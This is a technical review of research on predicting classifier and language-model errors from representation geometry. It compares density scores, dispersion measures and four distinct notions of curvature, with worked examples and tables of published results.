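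One remedy is to require that the distance between the representations of any two inputs x and y lie between a·|x − y| and b·|x − y|, for fixed positive numbers a and b. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes to an input from moving its representation far. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, encourages this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. It then fits one Gaussian per class and uses the resulting density as a measure of confidence. Another method, MIR, adds a second network that reconstructs the image from the representation, so the representation must retain more of the image.

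Stronger constraints did not reliably help. Postels and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of constraint and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. MIR was the only method for which a stronger constraint clearly went with a better ranking of right and wrong answers (rank correlation 0.96). They suspect that the distance-based methods perform poorly because straight-line distance between images is a poor measure of how similar their content is. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel space without changing what it shows.

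### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Density scores became popular as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score for this purpose in image classification in 2018, and others adapted it to text. In a typical test, a network trained on one dataset receives images from that dataset and from another, and the test measures how well the score separates the two. Researchers often present success on this test as evidence that a score will catch a classifier's mistakes.

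Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. A classifier may correctly label an ape of a breed it has never seen and mislabel an ordinary picture from its own test set. A detector of unfamiliar inputs gets credit for flagging the first image and passing the second, even though the classifier was wrong only on the second.

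A score that detects unfamiliar images well may predict errors much less well. Suppose a test has 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the classifier gets 45 of the familiar images and 40 of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A score that separates the two groups perfectly, but ranks images within each group at random, has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity. Its AUROC for errors is only 0.70, because more than half of the errors are on familiar images. If the unfamiliar images instead belong to classes that the network has no label for, it gets all 100 wrong, and the AUROC for errors rises to 0.84. Tests that draw their unfamiliar images only from new classes therefore overstate how well density scores predict errors on unfamiliar images from known classes.

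To compare how well scores identify errors, Jaeger and colleagues accepted images from highest to lowest confidence, computed the error rate among the accepted images at every possible cut-off, and averaged the results. A lower average is better. With five images and one error, the average is 0.04 if the wrong image has the lowest confidence and 0.46 if it has the highest. They applied this measure to several image datasets and to three kinds of change: unseen varieties of known classes, corruptions such as blur, and entirely new classes.

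The baseline was softmax confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label. The Mahalanobis score used the representations of a vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average error rate per 1,000 accepted images for the same type of network.

| Training dataset and test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
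| BREEDS (drawn from ImageNet), familiar images | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images added | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers added | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers, with digits absent from training added | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife cameras, with animals absent from training added | 267 | 360 |

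The Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax confidence on all six sets of familiar images and under all six changes that didn't affect the correct labels. It did better on most, but not all, of the tests with new classes. Average error rates in those tests are high for any score, because some cut-offs accept every image, including those the classifier cannot get right. If half the images belong to new classes, even a perfect ranking has an average error rate of about 15.3%.

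Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that can make density scores look better than they are. A confident network may assign a probability so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Many images then tie, and the softmax ranking loses information. On CIFAR-10, this rounding worsened the softmax result from 0.95 with 64-bit numbers to 3.48 with 32-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis result was 1.48, so the number format would have determined which method appeared better. Earlier comparisons that used vision transformers at standard precision may contain this error.

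Postels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. In one of these tests, they trained on midday scenes from a driving simulator and tested as the sun set and the rain grew heavier. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones.

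| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Simulated streets, changing light and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

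Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels. SNGP replaces the last layer with one that is sensitive to distance, but still derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. DDU and MIR derive theirs from the density of the representations. DDU did worse than softmax entropy on every dataset, and on the simulated streets it was slightly worse than guessing. MIR beat softmax entropy only on CIFAR-10, by less than 0.01.

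The density methods had been competitive at detecting unfamiliar images, so poor density estimates alone do not explain their failure here. Postels and colleagues suggest that representations contain much information unrelated to whether an answer is right. For example, a street at dusk may be far from the midday training scenes in representation space because it is dark, so a density score would mark the whole scene as uncertain even though the network still recognises the road.

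These studies, from 2021 and 2022, mostly compare density with softmax confidence as alternatives. They do not establish whether combining the two could predict error better than softmax confidence alone. Later research on language models has tested such combinations.

### Density scores for language models

Local density is harder to measure for language models. The developers of most large models do not publish their training data, so an outsider cannot measure how densely it covers a region. An answer also consists of many tokens, each with its own vector. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* recommends averaging the last-layer vectors of all generated tokens and computing one Mahalanobis score for the average.

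In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested this approach on the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets of questions and summaries. They rejected answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the average quality of those that remained. On their scale, 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is a perfect order. The scores based on averaged vectors were close to 0 or negative on most datasets. They were informative only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where they still did no better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

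The team then computed a Mahalanobis score for every token and averaged the scores instead of the vectors. This worked better than averaging the vectors on nearly every dataset, especially with vectors from the middle layers. One likely reason is that opposite displacements of two tokens cancel out in an average vector, but both still add to an average distance.

Another equally important change was fitting the Gaussian only to tokens from answers the team had already judged correct. This raised the result by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, compared with using all answers. The score then measures how close a representation is to those of known correct answers, rather than how common it is, and computing the score requires labels. The improvement therefore only weakly supports the original claim that errors occur where training data are sparse.

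The full method uses a linear regression, again with labelled answers, to combine the relative Mahalanobis scores from every layer. The table compares this method with the probability of the whole answer for Llama.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Density scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
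| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false beliefs) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions, long answers) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |

Density alone predicted errors less well than answer probability on four of these seven datasets, including the one with short factual questions. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone on five of the seven, with a large gain on MMLU, so density contains information that the probability lacks.

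Some of this advantage may come from using labels, which answer probability does not. A fairer comparison is with SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a small network to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is true. The density scores beat SAPLMA on six of the seven datasets, but only narrowly on GSM8k (0.606 against 0.598) and MMLU (0.504 against 0.481). On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored higher, with 0.522 against 0.394.

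The combined method did much worse on a dataset it had not been trained on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, compared with 0.277 for answer probability. A more cautious hybrid rule, which also uses both scores, had the best average rank in this test. Most of its advantage over answer probability came from MMLU (0.770 against 0.405) and SciQ (0.644 against 0.582). On the other three datasets, the two were within 0.04 of each other, and neither was consistently higher.

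They also used density to look for false claims within longer answers by Mistral 7B. It had an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 of a simple claim probability but below the 0.716 of a more refined probability measure. Combining density with the refined measure gave 0.750. The extra computation is 5 to 8 per cent of that needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers and compare them add more than 300 per cent. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and the team warns against relying on the method for data very different from the data used to fit it.

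### How widely representations spread

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that texts a model predicts badly have representations that lie closer together. This seems to contradict the density account, because if errors came from sparse regions, one might expect those representations to lie farther apart.

Dispersion here means the average cosine distance over all pairs of representations in a set. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probability to the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens.

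For each dataset, the study sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity and divided them into groups. The groups with lower perplexity had higher dispersion in the final layer. The pattern held for ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and for encyclopaedia articles, news and medical papers. It was absent in early layers and grew stronger in later ones. It appeared mainly after training, so the models learn it.

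Dispersion varied with correctness too. Li and colleagues built sets of 100 MMLU exam questions, varying the share that the model had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, dispersion rose steadily from 0.080 when all the answers were wrong to 0.140 when all were right. The perplexity of the questions hardly changed, from 4.42 to 4.53, so dispersion does not simply track perplexity. However, the correctly answered questions might have come from a wider mix of subjects, which would itself raise dispersion.

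Dispersion does not measure local density, because it averages over all pairs and so depends mostly on points that are far apart. Suppose 50 vectors point north and 50 point east. Their dispersion is about 0.51, yet each has 49 neighbours at a distance of zero. Then suppose 100 vectors in a high-dimensional space are all at a distance of 0.2 from one another. Their dispersion is 0.2, but none has a close neighbour. The first set is more dispersed and also locally denser.

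The reference set also differs, because the local claim concerns the distance from an input to the training data, while dispersion compares test passages with other test passages in the same group. Easy passages could be far from one another but each close to many training examples, and hard passages could be close together in a region with few training examples. The results of Li and colleagues are compatible with both possibilities and with their opposites.

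One of their experiments comes closer to a local measurement. They collected 500 groups of 100 passages, with every passage in a group leading up to the same ten tokens, and followed a small Llama model as it trained further on this kind of text. As the model's predictions improved, the passages within each group moved apart, and so did the groups. Local density therefore fell as the model improved, which shows that a sparser representation is not always a worse one. But the experiment compares one model at different times, so it does not indicate which inputs the model will get wrong. If all distances grow by the same factor, for example, every density changes but the ranking of inputs by density stays the same.

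Dispersion is also hard to use on single inputs because it is defined only for a set. Li and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion and inspecting the low end. A user could instead score each question by its average distance from the others, but the experiment with mixed sets did not test this. In the ICLR abstract of *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, they claim that dispersion can predict accuracy in new domains, but in the full text they describe it more cautiously, as a sign of relative difficulty.

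Li and colleagues' best evidence that dispersion predicts accuracy comes from a test in which they labelled a fifth of MMLU, fitted a curve from dispersion to accuracy, and applied it to unseen questions. The average error was between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and a random fifth of them would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about one point without measuring dispersion. The curve would be more useful if it worked on a dataset with no labels, but Li and colleagues describe it as specific to one model and one domain.

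They also compared whole models, using a different measurement. For mathematics, they took the vectors that a model's output layer assigns to tokens, and added the average distance among digits to the average distance between digits and ordinary words. They report that this sum ranks nine Qwen models perfectly by their accuracy on mathematics problems, with rank correlations above 0.95. Their published distances for eight models do not support this across sizes. The sum is 2.64 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores 83.9 per cent, but 2.21 for a 14-billion-parameter model that scores 93.9 per cent. The rank correlation calculated from all eight models is about 0.43. The sum correctly orders models of the same size, but each of these comparisons involves only two or three models.

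To test whether dispersion affects performance, Li and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with an added term that either pushed representations apart or squeezed them together. With the best learning rate, perplexity after 1,000 steps was 83.0 without the added term. Squeezing raised it to 101.7, and pushing lowered it slightly to 82.0. When the training data mixed encyclopaedia text and computer code, pushing the representations of the two kinds apart helped more, lowering perplexity on the encyclopaedia text from 166.9 to 155.2. These models were at a very early stage of training, and the team says the results do not settle whether dispersion causes better prediction.

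## Four different quantities called curvature

Researchers have also tried to predict errors from curvature, but they use the word for at least four quantities, which are computed from different data and can disagree.

| Quantity | What it is computed from | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold curvature | The representations around one point | The surface bends sharply |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | A graph that links each point to its neighbours | The two ends of a link have overlapping neighbourhoods |
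| Trajectory curvature | The representations of successive tokens in a text | The path turns sharply from one token to the next |
| Loss curvature | The model's loss around one input | The slope of the loss changes quickly |

### Manifold curvature

Near a point on a smooth surface, the gap between the surface and its tangent plane at that point is about κs²/2, where s is the distance from the point and κ is the curvature in the direction of movement. A circle of radius R has κ = 1/R, so a smaller circle bends more. On a surface, κ usually varies with direction. The second fundamental form captures all these values by taking a direction in the tangent plane and giving the rate and direction in which the surface bends away from the plane.

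For a sheet in ordinary space, the largest and smallest values of κ at a point are its principal curvatures. There are several ways to combine them into one number, and a shape that is bent by one measure can be flat by another.

| Shape | Principal curvatures | Average size, ignoring signs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cylinder of radius 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sphere of radius 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
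| Centre of a saddle | 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |

Rolling up a flat sheet bends it in only one direction at each point, so the product is also zero for a swiss roll, no matter how tightly it is rolled.

A d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space can bend towards any of D − d perpendicular directions, with d principal curvatures for each. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, average the absolute values of all d(D − d) curvatures and call the result the mean absolute principal curvature. This average depends on D, the width of the layer. If a surface bends towards only one of 500 perpendicular directions, the other 499 contribute zeros, so adding unused coordinates lowers the score without changing the shape. A classifier for ten labels has ten numbers in its last layer and often hundreds in the layer before, so the average could jump between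 those layers for this reason alone.

Like density, curvature depends on the scale of the representations, which can change without changing the network's answers. Multiplying every representation by 10 divides every curvature by 10.

Kaufman and Azencot estimate the curvature around an image from 1,024 near-copies of it. They write each colour channel, which is a grid of numbers, as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and make each copy by deleting a different combination of the ten weakest patterns (2¹⁰ = 1,024). They pass the copies through the network and collect the vectors at one layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which these vectors vary most, and the top d directions form a tangent plane, where d is estimated separately. Each remaining coordinate is a height above this plane. They fit a quadratic function to each height by least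 squares, and the eigenvalues of that function's matrix of second derivatives are the principal curvatures.

Kaufman and Azencot use artificial copies of each image because its real neighbours are too far away. Curvature is a second derivative, so estimating it requires many points close together, but image datasets are sparse and high-dimensional. Kaufman and Azencot call curvature estimates from such data "extremely noisy and unreliable". They also tried making neighbours by rotating and shifting the images, but these were further away than the ones made by deleting patterns.

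The copies solve the sparsity problem but change what the method measures. Each copy is the original minus some of the same ten patterns, so all 1,024 lie on a flat patch of pixel space with at most ten dimensions. In deeper layers, the estimate therefore describes how the network bends that small patch, which may differ from how the surface through different photographs bends. The estimate for the input layer was close to zero (0.00016), as expected for a flat patch.

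Kaufman and Azencot checked their code on spheres and ellipsoids, where the exact curvature is known. The error fell quickly as they added points, but those surfaces have only two dimensions. On a real network they could check only whether repeated estimates agreed, and estimates that agree could still share a bias. The estimates agreed in the last five layers once each neighbourhood had 1,024 points.

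In *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023) use 40 real neighbours for each point. They fit one quadratic surface to the neighbours' heights in a single perpendicular direction, multiply the surface's principal curvatures together, and average the products over all the points in a class. A product is zero if the surface is flat in even one principal direction. It also changes greatly with scale, since the product of ten curvatures is about 0.001 if each is 0.5 and 1,024 if each is 2.

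Forty neighbours are also few for such a fit. A quadratic surface in m dimensions has m(m + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, so 40 heights are enough for at most eight dimensions, where there are 36 coefficients. The published procedure sets m to one less than the number of directions in which the neighbourhood varies at all. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a point and its 40 neighbours normally vary in 40 directions, so m is 39 and there are 780 unknowns. Infinitely many surfaces then fit the data exactly, and the score depends on which one the software returns. Ma and colleagues illustrated the measure on two-dimensional surfaces in three-dimensional space, where this problem doesn't arise.

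Another measure requires less computation because it fits a d-dimensional plane to a point's neighbours by PCA and omits the quadratic fit. Its value is the share of the neighbours' variance that the plane leaves unexplained. This share is zero if the neighbours lie exactly on a plane, and it grows as the surface bends.

### How sparse sampling looks like bending

On a circle, this measure changes with the size of the neighbourhood even though the curvature is constant. At a distance s along a circle of radius R, the gap from the tangent line is about s²/(2R). If R is 10 centimetres, the gap is about 0.05 centimetres after 1 centimetre and 0.2 centimetres after 2. If the neighbours are spread evenly up to a distance h on either side of the point, their variance along the tangent is about h²/3 and the variance of their gaps is about h⁴/(45R²). The unexplained share is therefore about h²/(15R²),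 so doubling h roughly quadruples both the share and the gap at the edge.

If a researcher always takes the 20 nearest neighbours, h depends on how densely the data cover the circle. The table gives the result for three densities on the same circle. In the last column, every point also has random noise perpendicular to the circle, with a standard deviation of 0.05 centimetres.

| Points per cm | Distance h to the furthest neighbour | Unexplained share, no noise | Unexplained share, with noise |
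|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 cm | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2 cm | 0.27% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 4 cm | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Without noise, a stretch with a quarter of the points looks 16 times as bent by this measure, although the curvature is the same everywhere. A study that used this measure could report that errors occur where the surface is strongly curved when they actually occur where data are sparse. With noise, the bias can also go the other way, and the densest stretch looks more bent than the middle one because the noise is large relative to the spacing between its points.

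Dividing the share by h² removes the effect in the noise-free column. Using a fixed search radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours also removes it, although sparse regions may then have too few points for a fit. With noise, dividing by h² fails because h² is small in the densest stretch, so the division magnifies the noise there.

The confusion is milder on higher-dimensional surfaces, where the distance to a point's neighbours barely changes with density. Cutting the density to a tenth makes the noise-free share a hundred times as large on a circle, but only 26 per cent larger on a 20-dimensional surface, where doubling the share takes a thousandfold drop in density.

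### How much data an estimate needs

Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, studied how fast the best possible estimate improves with the number of points, n. They consider the worst case among surfaces of a given smoothness whose reach is above some minimum, with points spread fairly evenly. On any such surface, the gap between a point and the tangent plane at another point is at most the squared distance between the two points divided by twice the reach, which generalises the formula for the circle.

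Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error for a surface with three bounded derivatives shrinks as n^(−3/d) for its position, n^(−2/d) for its tangent plane and n^(−1/d) for its curvature. The table shows how much more data is needed to halve each error.

| Dimension of the surface | Position | Tangent plane | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
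| 20 | 102 times | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |

Curvature is easier to estimate on smoother surfaces. On a ten-dimensional surface with four bounded derivatives, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. If a surface has only two bounded derivatives, no method can guarantee that more data will reduce the worst-case error. The dimension of the surrounding space doesn't affect these rates, as in the earlier result on fitting a surface to noisy points.

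A very small reach is a more serious obstacle. Aamari and Levrard prove that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, no estimator of curvature works for every surface, however large the sample. Two parts of the surface may pass so close to each other, like the turns of a swiss roll, that no method can determine which part a point belongs to.

Noise adds an error proportional to σ/h², where σ is the largest possible displacement and h the radius of the neighbourhood. On the 10-centimetre circle, a displacement of 0.05 centimetres is as large as the gap at a distance of 1 centimetre, so it could double the apparent curvature or cancel it. At 2 centimetres the gap is 0.2 centimetres, and the same displacement changes it by a quarter. Larger neighbourhoods reduce this error, but they also average over places where the curvature differs. The theory assumes that the dimension and smoothness of the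 surface are known. For a network's representations, researchers have to estimate the dimension, and nobody knows the smoothness.

### Ollivier–Ricci curvature

Ollivier–Ricci curvature avoids fitting a surface. It applies to a graph, which researchers usually make by linking each data point to its nearest neighbours, and it gives a score to each link. To score the link between x and y, spread one unit of sand evenly over the neighbours of x, then find the cheapest way to move it so that it lies evenly over the neighbours of y. Moving some sand costs the amount moved times the number of links it crosses. If W₁ is the lowest total cost and d is the distance between x and y, the score is

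κ(x, y) = 1 − W₁/d.

*Ollivier Ricci curvature on graphs obtained by removing edges from complete graphs* (2026) uses this version. *A Quantitative Analysis of Localized Robustness of MYCN in Neuroblastoma* (2016) explains that it is called a curvature because two small discs on a sphere are closer together than their centres, while on a saddle-shaped surface they are further apart.

Suppose four points A, B, C and D are all linked to one another. Spreading the sand evenly over the neighbours of A puts a third on each of B, C and D. Spreading it evenly over the neighbours of B puts a third on each of A, C and D. To get from the first arrangement to the second, only the third on B has to move, across one link to A. So W₁ = 1/3 and κ = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

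Suppose the link between x and y is a bridge. x is also linked to two points of its own, a and b, and y to two of its own, c and d. The sand starts on y, a and b and has to end up on x, c and d. The plan with the least total movement takes a third of the sand from y to c across one link, a third from a to x across one link, and a third from b to d across three links. The total is 5/3, so κ = −2/3.

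This score can be zero even when the manifold bends. In a ring where each point is linked to its two neighbors, every grain moves one link along, so W₁ = 1 and κ = 0. A ring of radius 1 gets the same score as a ring of radius 10, although the smaller ring's manifold curvature is ten times as high. Ollivier–Ricci curvature depends only on distances measured through the graph, and rolling up a sheet does not change those distances unless new links form between the turns.

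*Ollivier curvature of random geometric graphs converges to Ricci curvature* (2020) shows that when nearby points sampled at random from a manifold are linked, the graph's Ollivier curvature converges to the manifold's Ricci curvature as the number of points grows. Ricci curvature is positive on a sphere, zero on a plane or cylinder, and negative on a saddle. The result requires a suitable choice of distances and of how probability mass is spread around each point. It concerns graphs that link points within a set distance, whereas research on neural networks often fixes the number of neighbours.

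*Curvature calculations for antitrees* (2018) describes another version, which leaves some of the sand on the point itself. If a quarter stays there, the link in the group of four has a curvature of 1 instead of 2/3, and the bridge has a curvature of −1/2 instead of −2/3.

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) builds a separate graph for each class of images and links two points only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. It gives closer neighbours more weight, and it averages the curvature scores over all links and then over classes. For one layer of one network, the average was 0.042 with k = 5, −0.111 with k = 10 and −0.133 with k = 15. The sign of the average therefore means little by itself, and one can compare two networks only if k is the same for both.

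Their rule for linking points also affects which points enter the average. An isolated image may have its nearest neighbours in a dense cluster, but those neighbours have closer neighbours of their own. The isolated image then has no links and drops out of the average, even though it is the kind of point that should cause errors according to the density account. Hazratian and Zia also report a standard measure of connectedness, which is zero up to rounding error at every k they tried, so each graph is in separate pieces.

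Density affects this score differently from manifold curvature. If all the distances in a region double, every point keeps the same neighbours and the score doesn't change. But where a dense region borders a sparse one, the change in density alters which points are linked.

### When high curvature is a good sign

Under these definitions, the claim that curvature predicts failure can have opposite meanings. High manifold curvature means strong bending, which researchers expect to cause errors. High Ollivier–Ricci curvature means that neighbouring points share most of their neighbours, which researchers take as a sign of a coherent class. Ma and colleagues associate higher curvature with lower accuracy, while Hazratian and Zia associate it with higher accuracy, but the findings don't conflict because they concern different quantities.

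When the mean absolute principal curvature is high, the Ricci curvature can also be high, as on a sphere, but it can instead be negative, as at the centre of a saddle, or zero, as on a tightly rolled sheet. Neither quantity can therefore be treated as the negative of the other.

### Trajectory curvature

At a given layer of a language model, the vectors of successive tokens form a path. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, subtract each vector from the next to get the steps of the path. They define curvature as the angle between each step and the next, averaged over the text. The angle is 0 degrees for a straight path, 90 for a right-angled turn and 180 for a complete reversal. They mostly report "straightening", the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one, so a higher value means the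 path is straighter at the later layer than at the first.

In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) need a score for each token, so they average only the last three angles. These involve the current token and the four before it, so the score is available before the model produces the next token. Longer windows didn't improve their predictions.

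In a high-dimensional space, the angle between consecutive steps of a path through unrelated points averages about 120 degrees, not 90. Each step ends where the next one starts, so if that shared point lies far out in some direction, the first step tends to go out and the next to come back. This makes the expected cosine about −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. King and colleagues note that trajectory curvature is near chance level in a model's early layers.

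Trajectory curvature depends on the order of the tokens as much as on the shape of any surface. A path that zigzags across a flat sheet has high trajectory curvature. A path round a circle of radius 10 centimetres turns by about 5.7 degrees at each step when the steps are 1 centimetre long, and by about 11.5 degrees when they are 2 centimetres long. Wider spacing therefore makes the path look more bent, even though the measure has no neighbourhood size to choose.

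Hosseini and colleagues point out that the measure reduces all the dimensions of a representation to one number, so they add other measures as a check. One of these is Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. They first rescale every step to length 1, which makes Menger curvature equal to 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the turning angle. At any single point, it therefore contains the same information as the angle. The two can differ only in how they average over a text, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The other checks, which measure how many dimensions the path occupies and how elongated it is, are more independent.

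Some papers apply similar formulas to the path a single word takes from layer to layer. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compares the turns in this path with those of 1,000 artificial paths made from random vectors. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports 1 minus the cosine instead of the angle. These scores describe how a network revises its representation of a word, so they aren't comparable with scores for the path through a text.

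### Loss curvature

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a classifier, it is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. Its first derivatives with respect to the input show how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The second derivatives show how quickly those slopes change, and they form a square matrix called the Hessian, H. (Other research uses "loss curvature" for second derivatives with respect to the network's weights, which is a different quantity.)

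For an image of 3,072 numbers, H has more than nine million entries, so researchers estimate a summary of it. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) uses the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the loss curves up by 3 in one direction and down by 3 in another, this sum is 18, while the sum of the unsquared eigenvalues would be 0 and hide the curvature.

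To estimate that sum without computing H, one chooses a random vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1, moves the input by hv, where h is small, and subtracts the old slopes from the new ones. The difference divided by h is approximately Hv, and the average squared length of Hv over many random vectors approximates the sum of the squared eigenvalues. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses ten random vectors and h = 0.001, and reports that the results changed little with 5 or 20 vectors or with steps up to 0.1. With ten vectors, each image requires 11 slope computations.

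The main drawback for predicting errors is that a classifier's loss depends on the correct label, which is unknown for a new input. Using the network's own prediction instead changes the quantity being measured. The 2023 paper also averages the score over all stages of training to make it reliable, which is impossible with only the finished model.

Loss curvature can be unrelated to the shape of the data. Consider a linear classifier with two classes and a weight vector w, and let p be the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the curvature score is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian of the logistic loss with respect to the input, it equals p²(1 − p)²|w|⁴. For a given classifier, this score depends only on confidence. It is 0.0625|w|⁴ when p is 0.5 and more than 600 times smaller when p is 0.99. It is equally small when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes get the same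 low score as equally confident correct answers.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, have a loss that requires no labels. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the average curvature of this loss over a training set still tracks how much the model has memorised, but that the curvature for a single image doesn't reflect how many copies of it the training set contained.

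## Curvature as a predictor of errors within one model

Most classifiers have a linear last layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. This sum changes at a steady rate along a flat surface but at a varying rate along a curved one, so weights that fit one patch of a curved surface may be wrong for the next. Curvature also makes interpolation less accurate. If two data points on a circle are 4 centimetres apart, their midpoint lies about 0.2 centimetres inside the circle when the radius is 10 centimetres, and about 0.4 centimetres inside when the radius is 5. A network that fills gaps by averaging nearby examples therefore ends up further off the surface where the curvature is higher. *Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Data Publication* (2025) adds that strongly curved regions may contain rare or noisy samples and may lie near the boundaries between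 classes, where errors are more likely.

### When bending helps

A network may bend its representations specifically to separate classes, so a flatter surface may not be easier to read, contrary to the assumption behind this argument. Suppose the data lie on a line from −3 to 3, with one class between −1 and 1 and the other on both sides of it, so that no single cut separates them. If the network bends the line into a parabola by adding the coordinate x², a horizontal cut at height 1 separates the classes perfectly. Flattening the curve would bring the errors back.

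Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, derive a formula that covers both cases. For a linear readout of some quantity on a small patch of the surface, the average squared error is approximately

c² + s²|δ|² + ½s⁴|H − K|².

Here s is the size of the patch, c is the readout's average error on it, and δ is the gap between the true slope and the readout's slope. H describes how the true quantity curves along the surface. K describes how the readout curves, which depends on its weights and on how the surface bends.

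Suppose the quantity to recover is x², so H is 2. At the bottom of the parabola, a readout of the height also has a K of 2, and the error is zero. On the flat line, K is 0, the best linear readout is a constant, and the error is ½s⁴ × 4, or 2s⁴. The error therefore depends on whether the surface bends in the same way as the answer, not just on how much it bends.

Training can also create curvature that the data did not have. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) studies small networks that classify points described by two angles. These points form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, so distances along it are the same as on a flat sheet. The trained networks' representations did have curvature. Adding noise to the angles during training lowered it near the centres of the classes, and enough noise made it negative there. The same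 inputs can thus have quite different curvature in two networks.

### Class curvature and class accuracy

The main evidence that curvature is associated with errors comes from comparisons between classes. Ma and colleagues trained 13 image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each class, they computed the average curvature of the representations in the last hidden layer, using 40 neighbours for each point. They then correlated each class's curvature with the network's accuracy on that class.

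More curved classes had lower accuracy on all three datasets, most consistently on CIFAR-100. The correlation there was −0.65 for ResNet-18 and −0.64 for VGG-16, two common networks. Curvature accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in accuracy between classes, compared with the 6 to 8 per cent that Brown and colleagues found for dimension on the same dataset. Every class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the result. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have only ten classes each, so a correlation on either must exceed 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

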